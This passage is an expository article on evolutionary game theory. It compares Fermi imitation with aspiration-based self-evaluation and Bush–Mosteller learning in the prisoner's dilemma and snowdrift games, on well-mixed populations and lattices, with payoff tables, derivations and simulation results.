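# Aspiration learning and Fermi imitation in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games

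## The two games and the two ways of changing strategy

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when the payoff to each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s to explain conflict between animals. In their version, payoff is reproductive success, so animals that do well leave more offspring, which behave as their parents did. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) also describes a cultural interpretation, in which people copy behaviour that seems successful, so it can spread without births or deaths. Models of human cooperation mostly use the cultural interpretation.

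An evolutionary game model needs a game, which sets the payoffs, and an update rule, which sets how players change strategy after receiving them. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) reports that outcomes are highly sensitive to the update rule. In one family of rules, players copy others who earn more. In the other, each player compares their own payoff only with their aspiration level, the payoff they consider satisfactory.

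### The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

In both games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Two cooperators each get the reward R, and two defectors each get the punishment P. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Two stamp collectors who trade by post are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can send the promised stamp or an empty envelope. A stamp is worth b to the person who receives it and a smaller amount, c, to the person who gives it up. If the other collector sends a stamp, an honest collector gains b − c and a cheat gains b. If the other sends nothing, the honest collector loses c and the cheat loses nothing. Defection dominates because a cheat does better by c whatever the other collector does. If both cheat,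 each gets nothing, though each would have gained b − c had both sent stamps. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) uses this version, known as the donation game.

Computer simulations more often use the weak prisoner's dilemma, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where b is now the temptation and exceeds 1. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, took these payoffs from Martin Nowak and Robert May. A single number describes the whole game, but both actions earn zero against a defector, so defection is strictly better only against a cooperator. Szabó and Tőke also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. In the weak version, this means b < 2.

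The snowdrift game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that S > P. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift that blocks the road, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each driver and clearing the road costs c in labour, again with b > c. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, neither gets home and both get 0. So T > R > S > P, and a driver does better to shovel when the other stays in the car.

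| Game | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | b | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 |
| Snowdrift game, divided through by b − c/2 | 1 | 1 − r | 1 + r | 0 |

The last row uses the cost ratio r = c/(2b − c), which is near 0 when the cost c of shovelling is much smaller than the benefit b of getting home, and near 1 when c is almost as large as b.

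Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, distinguish the games by greed and fear. Greed means that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T > R). Fear means that a player loses by cooperating with a defector (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The snowdrift game, which they call chicken, has only greed, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

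This is enough to keep some cooperators alive. Take a large well-mixed population, one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let x be the fraction of cooperators. With the rescaled payoffs, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)(1 − r) on average and a defector earns x(1 + r). Subtract the second from the first and most of the terms cancel:

cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff = 1 − r − x

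Cooperators earn more than defectors when their share of the population, x, is below 1 − r, and less when it is above. If the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads, the population settles at x = 1 − r from either side. Traulsen and Hauert give the general formula x = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P), which equals 1 − r for the snowdrift payoffs. If getting home is worth 4 and shovelling costs 2, then r = 1/3, and two thirds of the drivers shovel, with an average payoff of about 2.67 each. If everyone shovelled, each would get 3, so the snowdrift game is still a dilemma, though a milder one than the prisoner's dilemma.

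In the donation game, the same difference is −c for every x, so cooperators always get a lower payoff than defectors. In a well-mixed population where strategies with higher payoffs spread, the share of cooperators falls to zero.

### The Fermi rule

"The better-paid strategy grows" is a statement about a population. Somebody has to do the switching, and the Fermi rule is the usual account of how. Player i looks at another player j and copies j's strategy with probability

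1 / (1 + exp[(P_i − P_j)/K])

where P_i and P_j are the two players' payoffs (P without a subscript remains the payoff for mutual defection). The number K is the noise. Many authors write β = 1/K instead and call it the selection intensity, so K = 0.1 and β = 10 describe the same players.

Fermi imitation is named after the Fermi–Dirac distribution in physics, which gives the probability that a particle such as an electron occupies a state of a given energy at a given temperature. The imitation formula has the same shape, with the payoff difference in place of the energy and K in place of the temperature, which is why Traulsen and Hauert describe β as an inverse temperature. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) defines the process with the equivalent formula ½[1 + tanh((P_j − P_i)/2K)].

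For example, in a weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.1, a cooperator with two cooperators among its four neighbours earns 2. If one of its defecting neighbours also has two cooperating neighbours, that defector earns 2.2. Given this difference of 0.2, the cooperator's chance of copying the defector is 1/(1 + e^−2), about 0.88, at K = 0.1, and 1/(1 + e^−0.4), about 0.60, at K = 0.5.

| Neighbour's payoff minus one's own | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 10 |
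|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.525 |

As the top row shows, players sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing worse than they are. At K = 0.5 they do so two times in five when the gap is small. In the limit of very small K they never do this, and only the order of the payoffs matters, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. When β is small, the curve is nearly a straight line, ½ + β(P_j − P_i)/4. This is weak selection, where payoffs barely affect the choice. Theorists like this limit because they can solve models exactly there, though it is debatable how much an almost random player resembles a person.

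Copying also cannot bring in a strategy that no one plays, so once everyone cooperates or everyone defects, the population stays that way unless the modeller adds random mutation.

### The self-evaluation rule

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, keep the Fermi formula and put the aspiration level A where the neighbour's payoff stood:

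1 / (1 + exp[(P_i − A)/K])

This is now the probability that player i switches to the other strategy. The arithmetic is the same as before, so a player whose payoff is 0.2 below A switches with probability 0.88 at K = 0.1 and 0.60 at K = 0.5, while a player whose payoff is 0.2 above A still switches with probability 0.12 and 0.40, respectively. In the simplest models, A is fixed and the same for every player.

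The two formulas look alike but behave very differently. If everyone defects in the weak prisoner's dilemma, every payoff is 0, and under the Fermi rule no player ever changes strategy. Under self-evaluation with A = 0.5 and K = 0.1, each player who gets a turn starts cooperating with probability above 0.99, even though cooperating among defectors also earns 0. The rule uses the payoff of the player's current strategy but no estimate of what the other strategy would earn, so dissatisfied players keep switching. A self-evaluating population therefore never gets stuck in one state, and modellers can describe its long-run average mixture of strategies without adding mutation.

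When K is close to zero, the rule becomes strict, and a player keeps its strategy if the payoff reaches A and changes it otherwise. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, call this limit "Satisfied-Stay, Unsatisfied-Shift" and point out that it is one of several possible rules. A strict rule specifies whether a satisfied cooperator, an unsatisfied cooperator, a satisfied defector and an unsatisfied defector each cooperate or defect next, which gives sixteen possible rules. Most of the literature studies only Satisfied-Stay, Unsatisfied-Shift, and the term "aspiration dynamics" nearly always refers to it.

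### Bush–Mosteller learning

A self-evaluator is always either a cooperator or a defector. A Bush–Mosteller learner carries a probability of cooperating, p, and adjusts it after every round. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, give the version that most recent work follows. The player first turns the payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1,

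s = tanh[h(P_i − A)]

which is positive when the payoff beats the aspiration level. The sensitivity h sets how sharply the stimulus responds (Ezaki and colleagues write it β, which invites confusion with the selection intensity). The new value of p then depends on what the player did and how it turned out.

| Last action | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | s ≥ 0 | p + (1 − p)s |
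| Cooperated | s < 0 | p + ps |
| Defected | s ≥ 0 | p − ps |
| Defected | s < 0 | p − (1 − p)s |

A player becomes more likely to repeat an action after a good payoff and less likely after a bad one. The factors p and 1 − p make each change in the probability of cooperating, p, a fraction of its remaining distance to 0 or 1. The probability therefore stays between 0 and 1, which is a useful check on code. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, 2024) swaps the two defection cases, so a satisfied defector's probability of cooperating can fall below zero.

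For example, suppose a player with A = 0.5, h = 0.2 and p = 0.4 cooperates with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate. With the payoffs Ezaki and colleagues use (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the player receives 3, 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1.5. That is 1 above the aspiration level, so s = tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197, and the new p is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.197 ≈ 0.52. If all four neighbours had defected, the average would have been 0, s would have been about −0.1, and p would have dropped to 0.36.

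A given payoff can raise or lower p, depending on A. If the same player defects among four defectors, the payoff is 1. With A = 0.5 this payoff is satisfactory, so defection is slightly reinforced and p falls to 0.36. With A = 1.5 it is disappointing, so p rises to 0.46.

A self-evaluator is in effect a Bush–Mosteller learner who forgets everything between rounds and starts again from p = ½. Setting p = ½ in any of the four cases of the Bush–Mosteller rule gives a probability of (1 + s)/2 of repeating the last action, which equals the self-evaluator's probability if h = β/2. Memory makes a real difference to behaviour. With A = 0.5 and h = 0.2, a Bush–Mosteller learner who has reached p = 0.95, cooperates and receives a payoff of 0 will cooperate again with probability 0.86, compared with 0.45 for the matching self-evaluator.

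Izquierdo and colleagues use an older variant by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. It divides the gap between payoff and aspiration by the largest gap the game allows, and multiplies every step by a separate learning rate. The four cases work the same way.

These rules draw on both economics and psychology. In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough and stop there, which he called satisficing. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* uses a simple form of this idea, in which an agent seeks a target payoff, the aspiration level, and a behaviour that will sustain it. The learning part goes back to Edward Thorndike's animal experiments of the 1890s. They led to the "law of effect", which holds that animals tend to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and to drop those followed by discomfort. In a 1955 book, Robert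 Bush and Frederick Mosteller described this kind of learning with equations for changing probabilities. Economists later combined the two ideas, as Kulkarni and Brunswicker recount.

### What a player has to know

Under the Fermi rule, a player must see another player's strategy and payoff. Seeing the payoff is a demanding requirement. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) remark in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that people observe what others do but not necessarily what they earn. A self-evaluator needs only their own payoff, a standard to compare it with, and the knowledge that another strategy exists. A Bush–Mosteller learner also needs a running value of p, and can learn without knowing what the neighbours chose or even that they exist.

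Knowing other players' payoffs does not always lead to better choices. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026), which calls imitation rules extrinsic and aspiration rules intrinsic, shows this with a public goods game. Each of N players may pay into a pot, which the organiser multiplies by m and divides equally among all of them, contributors or not. When m exceeds N, each unit a player contributes returns more than one unit to that player, so even a selfish player gains by contributing. But because everyone receives the same share of the pot, it cancels out of P_i − P_j, leaving only the difference in what the two players paid in. Free-riders therefore always earn more than contributors, and Fermi imitators copy them at a rate that does not depend on m. The paper proves that when every defector in a well-mixed population out-earns every cooperator, this kind of imitation,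 with unbiased mutation, cannot hold average cooperation above one half, whereas aspiration-based rules can.

Imitation also has advantages. Zheng and colleagues note that it spares the player from processing a complicated environment. A neighbour's payoff is also a value actually earned in the same game, whereas a model with a fixed aspiration level A simply assumes that level.

### Well-mixed populations, lattices and Monte Carlo steps

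In a well-mixed population, every player faces the same average mixture of opponents, so the fraction of cooperators is enough to describe the population's state. This makes the mathematics tractable but poorly represents a village or an office, where people deal with the same few others repeatedly. Network models include this structure. Each player occupies a node and plays only with players on linked nodes, and the number of links a node has is its degree.

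The standard network is the square lattice, a grid of L × L players, each with four neighbours (up, down, left and right). Simulations usually use periodic boundaries, which join the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom so that players at the edges also have four neighbours. Cooperators on a lattice can end up playing mostly with other cooperators, which can help them survive. This effect is called network reciprocity.

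A run typically begins with strategies scattered at random. In each elementary update, the program picks a player and one of its neighbours at random, works out both payoffs and applies the Fermi formula. If the player uses self-evaluation, the program doesn't pick a neighbour. A Monte Carlo step on an L × L lattice consists of L² updates, so each player gets one turn on average, but because players are picked at random, about 37% get none in any given step. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses a 200 × 200 lattice, so one step is 40,000 updates. After many steps, the fraction of cooperators stops drifting and only fluctuates, and papers report its average over this stationary period. The average is least reliable where cooperators or defectors are close to dying out, so Szabó and Tőke used lattices of up to L = 1,000 there to reduce the statistical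 error.

Some models instead update all players at once. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) does this on irregular networks of 1,000 nodes, with K = 0.1. The two schemes may give different results, because with simultaneous updates a player may copy a neighbour who is changing strategy at the same moment.

Papers also compute payoffs differently, which complicates comparisons between them. Szabó and Tőke sum a player's payoffs over all the games in a round, including one against itself, while Ezaki and colleagues average over the four neighbours. With four neighbours and no self-play, a summed payoff difference is four times the averaged one, so K = 0.1 with sums gives the same behaviour as K = 0.025 with averages. The aspiration level A must be rescaled in the same way. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, A = 1 is modest for a player who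 sums four payoffs, but it is the most a cooperator can earn when payoffs are averaged.

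## When everyone imitates by the Fermi rule

Models that combine imitation with self-evaluation need a baseline, and the usual one is a population in which every player uses the Fermi rule.

### A well-mixed population

Let π_C and π_D be the mean payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In each update, one random player looks at another. The share of cooperators, x, can change only if the two play different strategies. With probability x(1 − x) a defector is looking at a cooperator, and x rises if the defector copies. With the same probability a cooperator is looking at a defector, and x falls if the cooperator copies. The Fermi formula supplies the two chances of copying, so with u = β(π_C − π_D) and time t in Monte Carlo steps,

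dx/dt = x(1 − x) [1/(1 + e^−u) − 1/(1 + e^u)]

The bracket equals (e^u − 1)/(e^u + 1), which is tanh(u/2). So

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2]

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, derive the same equation with 1/K in place of β. Since tanh has the same sign as its argument, the strategy with the higher payoff always grows. The older replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), has the same rest points, but its rate of change has no upper bound as the payoff difference grows, whereas tanh never exceeds 1. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* points out that the two equations agree, apart from a constant factor, only under weak selection.

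In the donation game π_C − π_D = −c, so x falls from any starting point. With c = 1, cooperators drop from half the population to 1% in about 5 steps at β = 10, 10 steps at β = 1 and 92 steps at β = 0.1. Noise only slows the decline, and even a steady supply of random mutants cannot lift average cooperation above one half, by the theorem of Foster and colleagues. In the weak prisoner's dilemma the difference is −(b − 1)x, which shrinks as cooperators disappear, so the decline slows but never reverses.

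In the snowdrift game π_C − π_D = 1 − r − x, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(1 − r − x)/2]

Any mixed population again settles at x = 1 − r. The selection intensity affects how fast it gets there but not where it settles.

The equation describes a very large population. In a finite population, chance could in principle remove the last cooperator or the last defector for good. Traulsen and Hauert note that for games with a stable mixture, the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with population size and with β, so it practically never happens in a snowdrift population of any appreciable size.

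### How a cluster survives on a lattice

Szabó and Tőke brought the Fermi rule to the square lattice in 1998, using the weak prisoner's dilemma with self-play. The payoff depends only on the player's strategy and on how many neighbours cooperate. For b = 1.4 it is:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defector's payoff | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

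In a 3 × 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, the cooperator at the centre earns 5, the four in the middle of the sides earn 4 and the four at the corners earn 3. Each defector touching the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.4. With K = 0.1, a defector that compares its payoff with that neighbour's will almost certainly switch to cooperating, and the block grows by one.

The newcomer is in a weak position. If it sits against the middle of the top side, it earns only 2, because its one cooperating neighbour is the player it copied. The defectors to its left and right now touch two cooperators each, the newcomer and a corner of the block, so they earn 2.8. If the newcomer compares itself with either of them, it goes back to defecting.

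However, those two defectors are also next to corner cooperators who earn 3, and a defector that compares itself with its corner neighbor copies it with probability 0.88. If one does so before the newcomer stops cooperating, the two cooperate with each other and both earn 3. The remaining defector on the other side earns only 2.8, so the new row is fairly safe. The two outcomes are about equally likely.

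A cluster of cooperators stops growing when it surrounds a defector on three sides. The defector earns 4.2, while its neighbours can earn at most 4 because each has at least one defecting neighbour. The neighbours start to copy the defector, and the cluster breaks up from the inside. At b = 1.4 and K = 0.1, growth and breakup balance with 51.5% of the lattice cooperating, whereas cooperation would die out in a well-mixed population.

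The share of cooperators falls in steps as b rises, and the reason can be seen from the same table with b left free. With k cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns k + 1 and a defector earns bk. These payoffs are equal at b = 1 + 1/k, which is 4/3 for k = 3 and 3/2 for k = 2. Szabó and Tőke found steps at exactly those values when K was small.

When b is close to 1, defectors live in small groups. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, more than anyone around it, so a neighbour soon copies it. But two adjacent defectors earn only 3b each. If b is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 that the surrounding cooperators earn, so one of the pair soon changes back. The defectors thus form a small "gang" that wanders randomly about the lattice, sometimes merging with another gang and sometimes vanishing.

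At noise level K = 0.5, defectors die out when the temptation payoff b is below 1.2687. The two strategies coexist between 1.2687 and 1.6644, and cooperators die out above 1.6644. At K = 0.1, cooperators survive until b = 1.8472. When Szabó and Tőke let players interact with eight neighbours, the value of b above which cooperators die out fell below 1.4 at every noise level they tried. Having more neighbours brings players closer to the well-mixed case, in which cooperators die out.

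### How much noise is best

These ranges are wide largely because of self-play, which gives every cooperator an extra payoff of 1 and defectors nothing. Without it, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earns k, while a defector with the same number earns bk. Cooperators can then win only where they have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors next to them. This is still true on the flat side of a block, where a cooperator earns 3 and the defector facing it earns b, but a corner cooperator earning 2 now loses to a neighbouring defector earning 2b.

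Szabó and colleagues removed self-play and measured, for many values of K, the largest b at which cooperators survive on the square lattice. This threshold peaks near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 both as K goes to zero and as K becomes very large. So on this lattice moderate error helps cooperators, and a population that imitates without error ends in full defection for any b above 1.

The block suggests why. Suppose b = 1.02. At K = 0.32, a defector with two cooperating neighbours copies a corner cooperator with probability 0.47 when it compares payoffs with it, although the cooperator earns slightly less. Along the flat sides, where cooperators earn much more, defectors copy them with probability 0.998. Noise of this size greatly weakens the effect of the cooperators' small disadvantage at the corners but barely changes the effect of their large advantage along the sides. At K = 0.01, the corner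 probability drops to 0.02, and the cluster erodes at every corner. At very large K, players ignore both payoff gaps.

Noise makes cooperation harder to sustain on the Kagome lattice, where each player also has four neighbours but the links form triangles that share corners. Szabó and colleagues found that the limit there is highest, at b = 3/2, when K approaches zero, and that it falls steadily as K rises. They conjecture that cooperation survives accurate imitation where overlapping triangles run through the whole network. In a triangle, a new cooperator is linked to the player it copied and probably also to one of that player's cooperating neighbours, so it does not start out alone like the newcomer on top of the block.

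### Why clusters fail in the snowdrift game

A lattice rescues some cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but in 2004 Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that it often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though that game is milder. They later gave their own account in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (2005). When r is small, the lattice raises cooperation above the well-mixed value of 1 − r. At moderate r it already lowers cooperation below that value, and at high r cooperators disappear, although they would always persist in a well-mixed population.

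The reason lies in who gains from a cooperating neighbour. In the donation game, replacing a defecting neighbour with a cooperating one adds b to a player's payoff, whichever strategy the player uses. In the snowdrift game it adds only r to a cooperator's payoff, from 1 − r to 1, but it adds 1 + r to a defector's. Crowding together therefore does little for the cooperators and a lot for any defector at the edge of the crowd. With four neighbours, no self-play and r = 0.5, the payoffs are:

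| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Defector's payoff | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

A lone cooperator earns 2 and each defector next to it earns 1.5, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator can spread on its own. If a defector copies it, each of the two cooperators earns 2.5 and the defector beyond the end of the pair still earns only 1.5, so the line can lengthen. But a defector in a gap between such lines, with three cooperating neighbours, earns 4.5, while the cooperators beside it earn at most 3.5. The gaps therefore stay open, and the clusters grow into thin branches.

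Taylor and Day (2004) contrast these finger-like clusters with the globular ones of the prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. The fingers extend into defector territory, which exposes nearly all their members to exploitation.

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, started from a small square of cooperators among defectors on a lattice with eight neighbours per player. In the snowdrift game, nearly everyone ended up cooperating for r below about 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.78, cooperation was often more than ten percentage points below the well-mixed level, and above 0.78 there was none. The upper threshold is r = 7/9, where a lone cooperator's payoff, 8(1 − r), equals that of a defector next to it, 1 + r. In a well-mixed population, 22% would still cooperate at that point.

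In the prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs, cooperators survived only when c/b was below about 0.15. Close to that limit they needed clusters of around 60 players, whereas in the snowdrift game one cooperator was enough to start an invasion.

Fu and colleagues also measured the shape of the clusters. They counted the links between cooperators, I, and the links from cooperators to defectors, O, and computed g = (2I − O)/(2I + O). In the prisoner's dilemma g always stayed above 0.5, so cooperators had on average more than three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. In the snowdrift game g turned negative at r ≈ 0.32. The pictures are better evidence of branching clusters than the sign of g, because a negative g means only that fewer than half of cooperators' neighbours cooperate, and random placement would also produce that once cooperators are a minority.

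### Does the result depend on the Fermi rule?

Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule rather than the Fermi rule. Each player looked at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. Fu and colleagues used the same kind of rule and report that extensive simulations with the Fermi function gave qualitatively the same results. Nowak and May, whose 1992 paper launched the study of games on lattices, used unconditional imitation, in which every player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the player did.

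Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) compared these rules in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, and simulated 10,000 players on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, repeating each game 100 times. They also ran every game on random networks with the same number of links per player, to separate the effect of having few partners from the effect of the lattice.

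Unconditional imitation greatly raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and on lattices with six or eight neighbours it also raised cooperation in the snowdrift game. Under the replicator rule, the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma almost vanished and the lattice lowered cooperation in the snowdrift game. The Fermi rule at β = 10, on the lattice with eight neighbours, gave much the same results as the replicator rule. The lattice had less effect at β = 1 and less still at β = 0.1. Roca and colleagues attribute the difference between unconditional imitation and the other rules to randomness. Unconditional imitation has none, so the straight edge of a cluster advances all at once, while random copying leaves it ragged.

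This resolves an apparent contradiction. Nowak and May found that spatial structure helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while Hauert and Doebeli found that it often hinders cooperation in the snowdrift game. Taylor and Day thought it "perplexing" that clusters should change shape where one game turns into the other, and Roca and colleagues objected that neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly at that boundary. The two results came from different update rules, and under any single rule the outcome changes smoothly from one game to the other.

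The comparison also corrected an earlier claim. In *Effects of space in 2×2 games*, Hauert (2002) found that lattices often promote cooperation, and Roca and colleagues cite the paper as claiming that this hardly depends on the update rule. They object that its simulations ran for only 48 steps on a 51 × 51 lattice, when well over 1,000 steps are necessary. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) also described the size of the effect as quite sensitive to the update rule, and the range in which lattices promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as quite limited.

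Network reciprocity can sustain cooperation on lattices of Fermi imitators, but only when the temptation is mild. Roca and colleagues judge the prisoner's dilemma by its average over the square of games with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0. In their units, the limit of c/b ≈ 0.15 that Fu and colleagues found corresponds to T ≈ 1.18 and S ≈ −0.18. The games in which cooperators survive therefore fill only a small corner of the square and barely change the average. Szabó and Tőke's large ranges come from self-play and from using the weak prisoner's dilemma, which lies on the edge of the square at S = 0.

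Theory for weak selection gives an even less hopeful answer. Ohtsuki and Nowak worked out what happens on random networks where every player has k links. As Roca and colleagues restate the result, imitation by pairwise comparison, the family to which the Fermi rule belongs, then ends in full defection in every prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, putting S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r into their formula gives

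x = 1 − r + (1 − 2r)/(k − 2)

up to a maximum of 1. The network raises cooperation when r is below one half and lowers it when r is above. With four links and r = 0.6, for instance, 30% cooperate instead of 40%.

The choice of rule matters so much that modellers need evidence about how real players change strategy, such as experiments with people on networks. Many studies simply adopt the Fermi rule. Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, apply it to devices that train a machine-learning model together without a central server. Each device sits on a square lattice and averages its model with those of its four neighbours. It either does its share of the work or takes its neighbours' improvements for free, and revises that choice by Fermi imitation. In the baseline simulation,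 fewer than 5% of devices cooperated. Rewarding devices with a good reputation and penalising those with a bad one brought cooperation close to 100% and raised the models' average accuracy from about 70% to 82%.

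## When players judge only their own payoff

In a population of only self-evaluators, some cooperators are always turning into defectors and some defectors into cooperators. The share of cooperators settles at the level where equal numbers switch each way.

### Where the flows balance

Let q_C be the probability that a cooperator who gets a turn switches to defection, and q_D the probability that a defector switches to cooperation. With π_C and π_D again for the mean payoffs of the two strategies, the self-evaluation rule gives

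q_C = 1/(1 + exp[β(π_C − A)]) and q_D = 1/(1 + exp[β(π_D − A)])

In a large well-mixed population the share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − x)q_D − x q_C

Unlike the equation for Fermi imitators, this one has no factor x(1 − x), so a population of defectors starts producing cooperators at once. The share stops moving when

x/(1 − x) = q_D/q_C

If defectors switch twice as readily as cooperators, for example, the population ends up with two cooperators for every defector.

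Under weak selection this can be solved by hand. The straight-line approximation to the Fermi curve gives q_C ≈ ½ − β(π_C − A)/4 and q_D ≈ ½ − β(π_D − A)/4. Subtract the first from the second and A cancels, which leaves q_D − q_C ≈ β(π_C − π_D)/4. The sum q_C + q_D is close to 1. Since x = q_D/(q_C + q_D), it follows that

x ≈ ½ + β(π_C − π_D)/8

which is the result Lim and Wittek obtain. With β this small, x is so close to one half that the payoffs can be worked out as if exactly half the population cooperated. A cooperator then earns (R + S)/2 and a defector (T + P)/2, so

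x ≈ ½ + β(R + S − T − P)/16

The aspiration level A cancels out. Raising it increases the switching probability of cooperators and defectors by the same amount, so the balance between the two strategies doesn't change.

| Game | R + S − T − P | Share of cooperators under weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | −2c | ½ − βc/8 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | −(b − 1) | ½ − β(b − 1)/16 |
| Snowdrift game, rescaled | 1 − 2r | ½ + β(1 − 2r)/16 |

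Cooperators are therefore always a minority in the prisoner's dilemma, but they are a majority in the snowdrift game when r is below one half. In both games, their share stays very close to 50%. At β = 0.1, it is 49.4% in a donation game with c = 0.5 and 50.4% in a snowdrift game with r = 0.2.

The population settles on the same side of one half even without the approximation, though. In the donation game a cooperator earns c less than a defector at every x, so cooperators are always more likely to switch, and x settles below one half however large β is. In the snowdrift game with r below one half, cooperators earn more than defectors at x = ½, so their share rises from there. At x = 1 − r both strategies earn the same and their players are equally likely to switch, but there are more cooperators, so their share falls. The resting point must therefore lie between ½ and 1 − r, whatever the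 values of β and A. When r is above one half, the same argument puts it between 1 − r and ½.

Among Fermi imitators, the share who cooperate settles at 1 − r. With r = 0.2, 80% of imitators cooperate, compared with a smaller majority of self-evaluators. With r = 0.7, 30% of imitators cooperate, and the share of self-evaluators is higher but still below half. Judging only one's own payoff therefore lowers cooperation when shovelling takes little effort and raises it when shovelling takes a lot.

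### Why the network stops mattering

The lattice changed a great deal for imitators, but under weak selection no network changes which strategy is more common among self-evaluators. Cooperation is more common exactly when R + S > T + P. Early proofs covered regular networks, where every player has the same number of links. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to networks of any shape, with links of different weights to represent partners who meet more or less often. The same condition holds when players have different aspiration levels and switching functions, as long as lower payoffs make each player more likely to switch.

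The proof starts from β = 0, where players ignore their payoffs and choose by independent coin tosses. Any given neighbour then cooperates half the time, regardless of what the player does or how the network is wired. So every player expects (R + S)/2 from cooperating and (T + P)/2 from defecting. When β rises slightly above zero, players become a little slower to leave the strategy with the higher average payoff, which is the same for everybody.

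Even at β = 0, imitators differ from players who judge only their own payoff, because copying makes neighbours alike whether or not the copier pays attention to payoffs. The network has its effect through this resemblance, and the strength of the resemblance depends on who is linked to whom. Self-evaluation does not make neighbours alike, so the network has no such effect.

Zhou and colleagues checked the prediction on random, regular and scale-free networks (in the last kind, a few players have very many links), each with 1,000 players and an average of six neighbours per player. They fixed S = 0, T = 5, P = 1 and β = 0.01, and varied R. On all three types of network, cooperation passed one half at R = 6, as predicted. They also tested all 112 connected networks of six players, giving each player a different switching function. The threshold stayed the same for self-evaluators but moved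 for imitators, even when only one of the six players had a different function.

R = 6 is more than T, so the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma when cooperation became the more common strategy. With the usual R = 3, the formula gives 49.8% cooperators at this β. The theorem concerns which strategy is slightly more common when choices are almost random, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may fail when players respond strongly to payoffs.

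It also excludes self-play, which matters for comparisons with Szabó and Tőke, whose model includes it. In their model, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 3 and a defector with the same neighbours earns 2b. Under weak selection, players who judge only their own payoff would therefore mostly cooperate whenever b is below 1.5.

The theorem has an exception. If cooperators aspire to A_C and defectors to A_D, the condition becomes

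R + S > T + P − 2(A_D − A_C)

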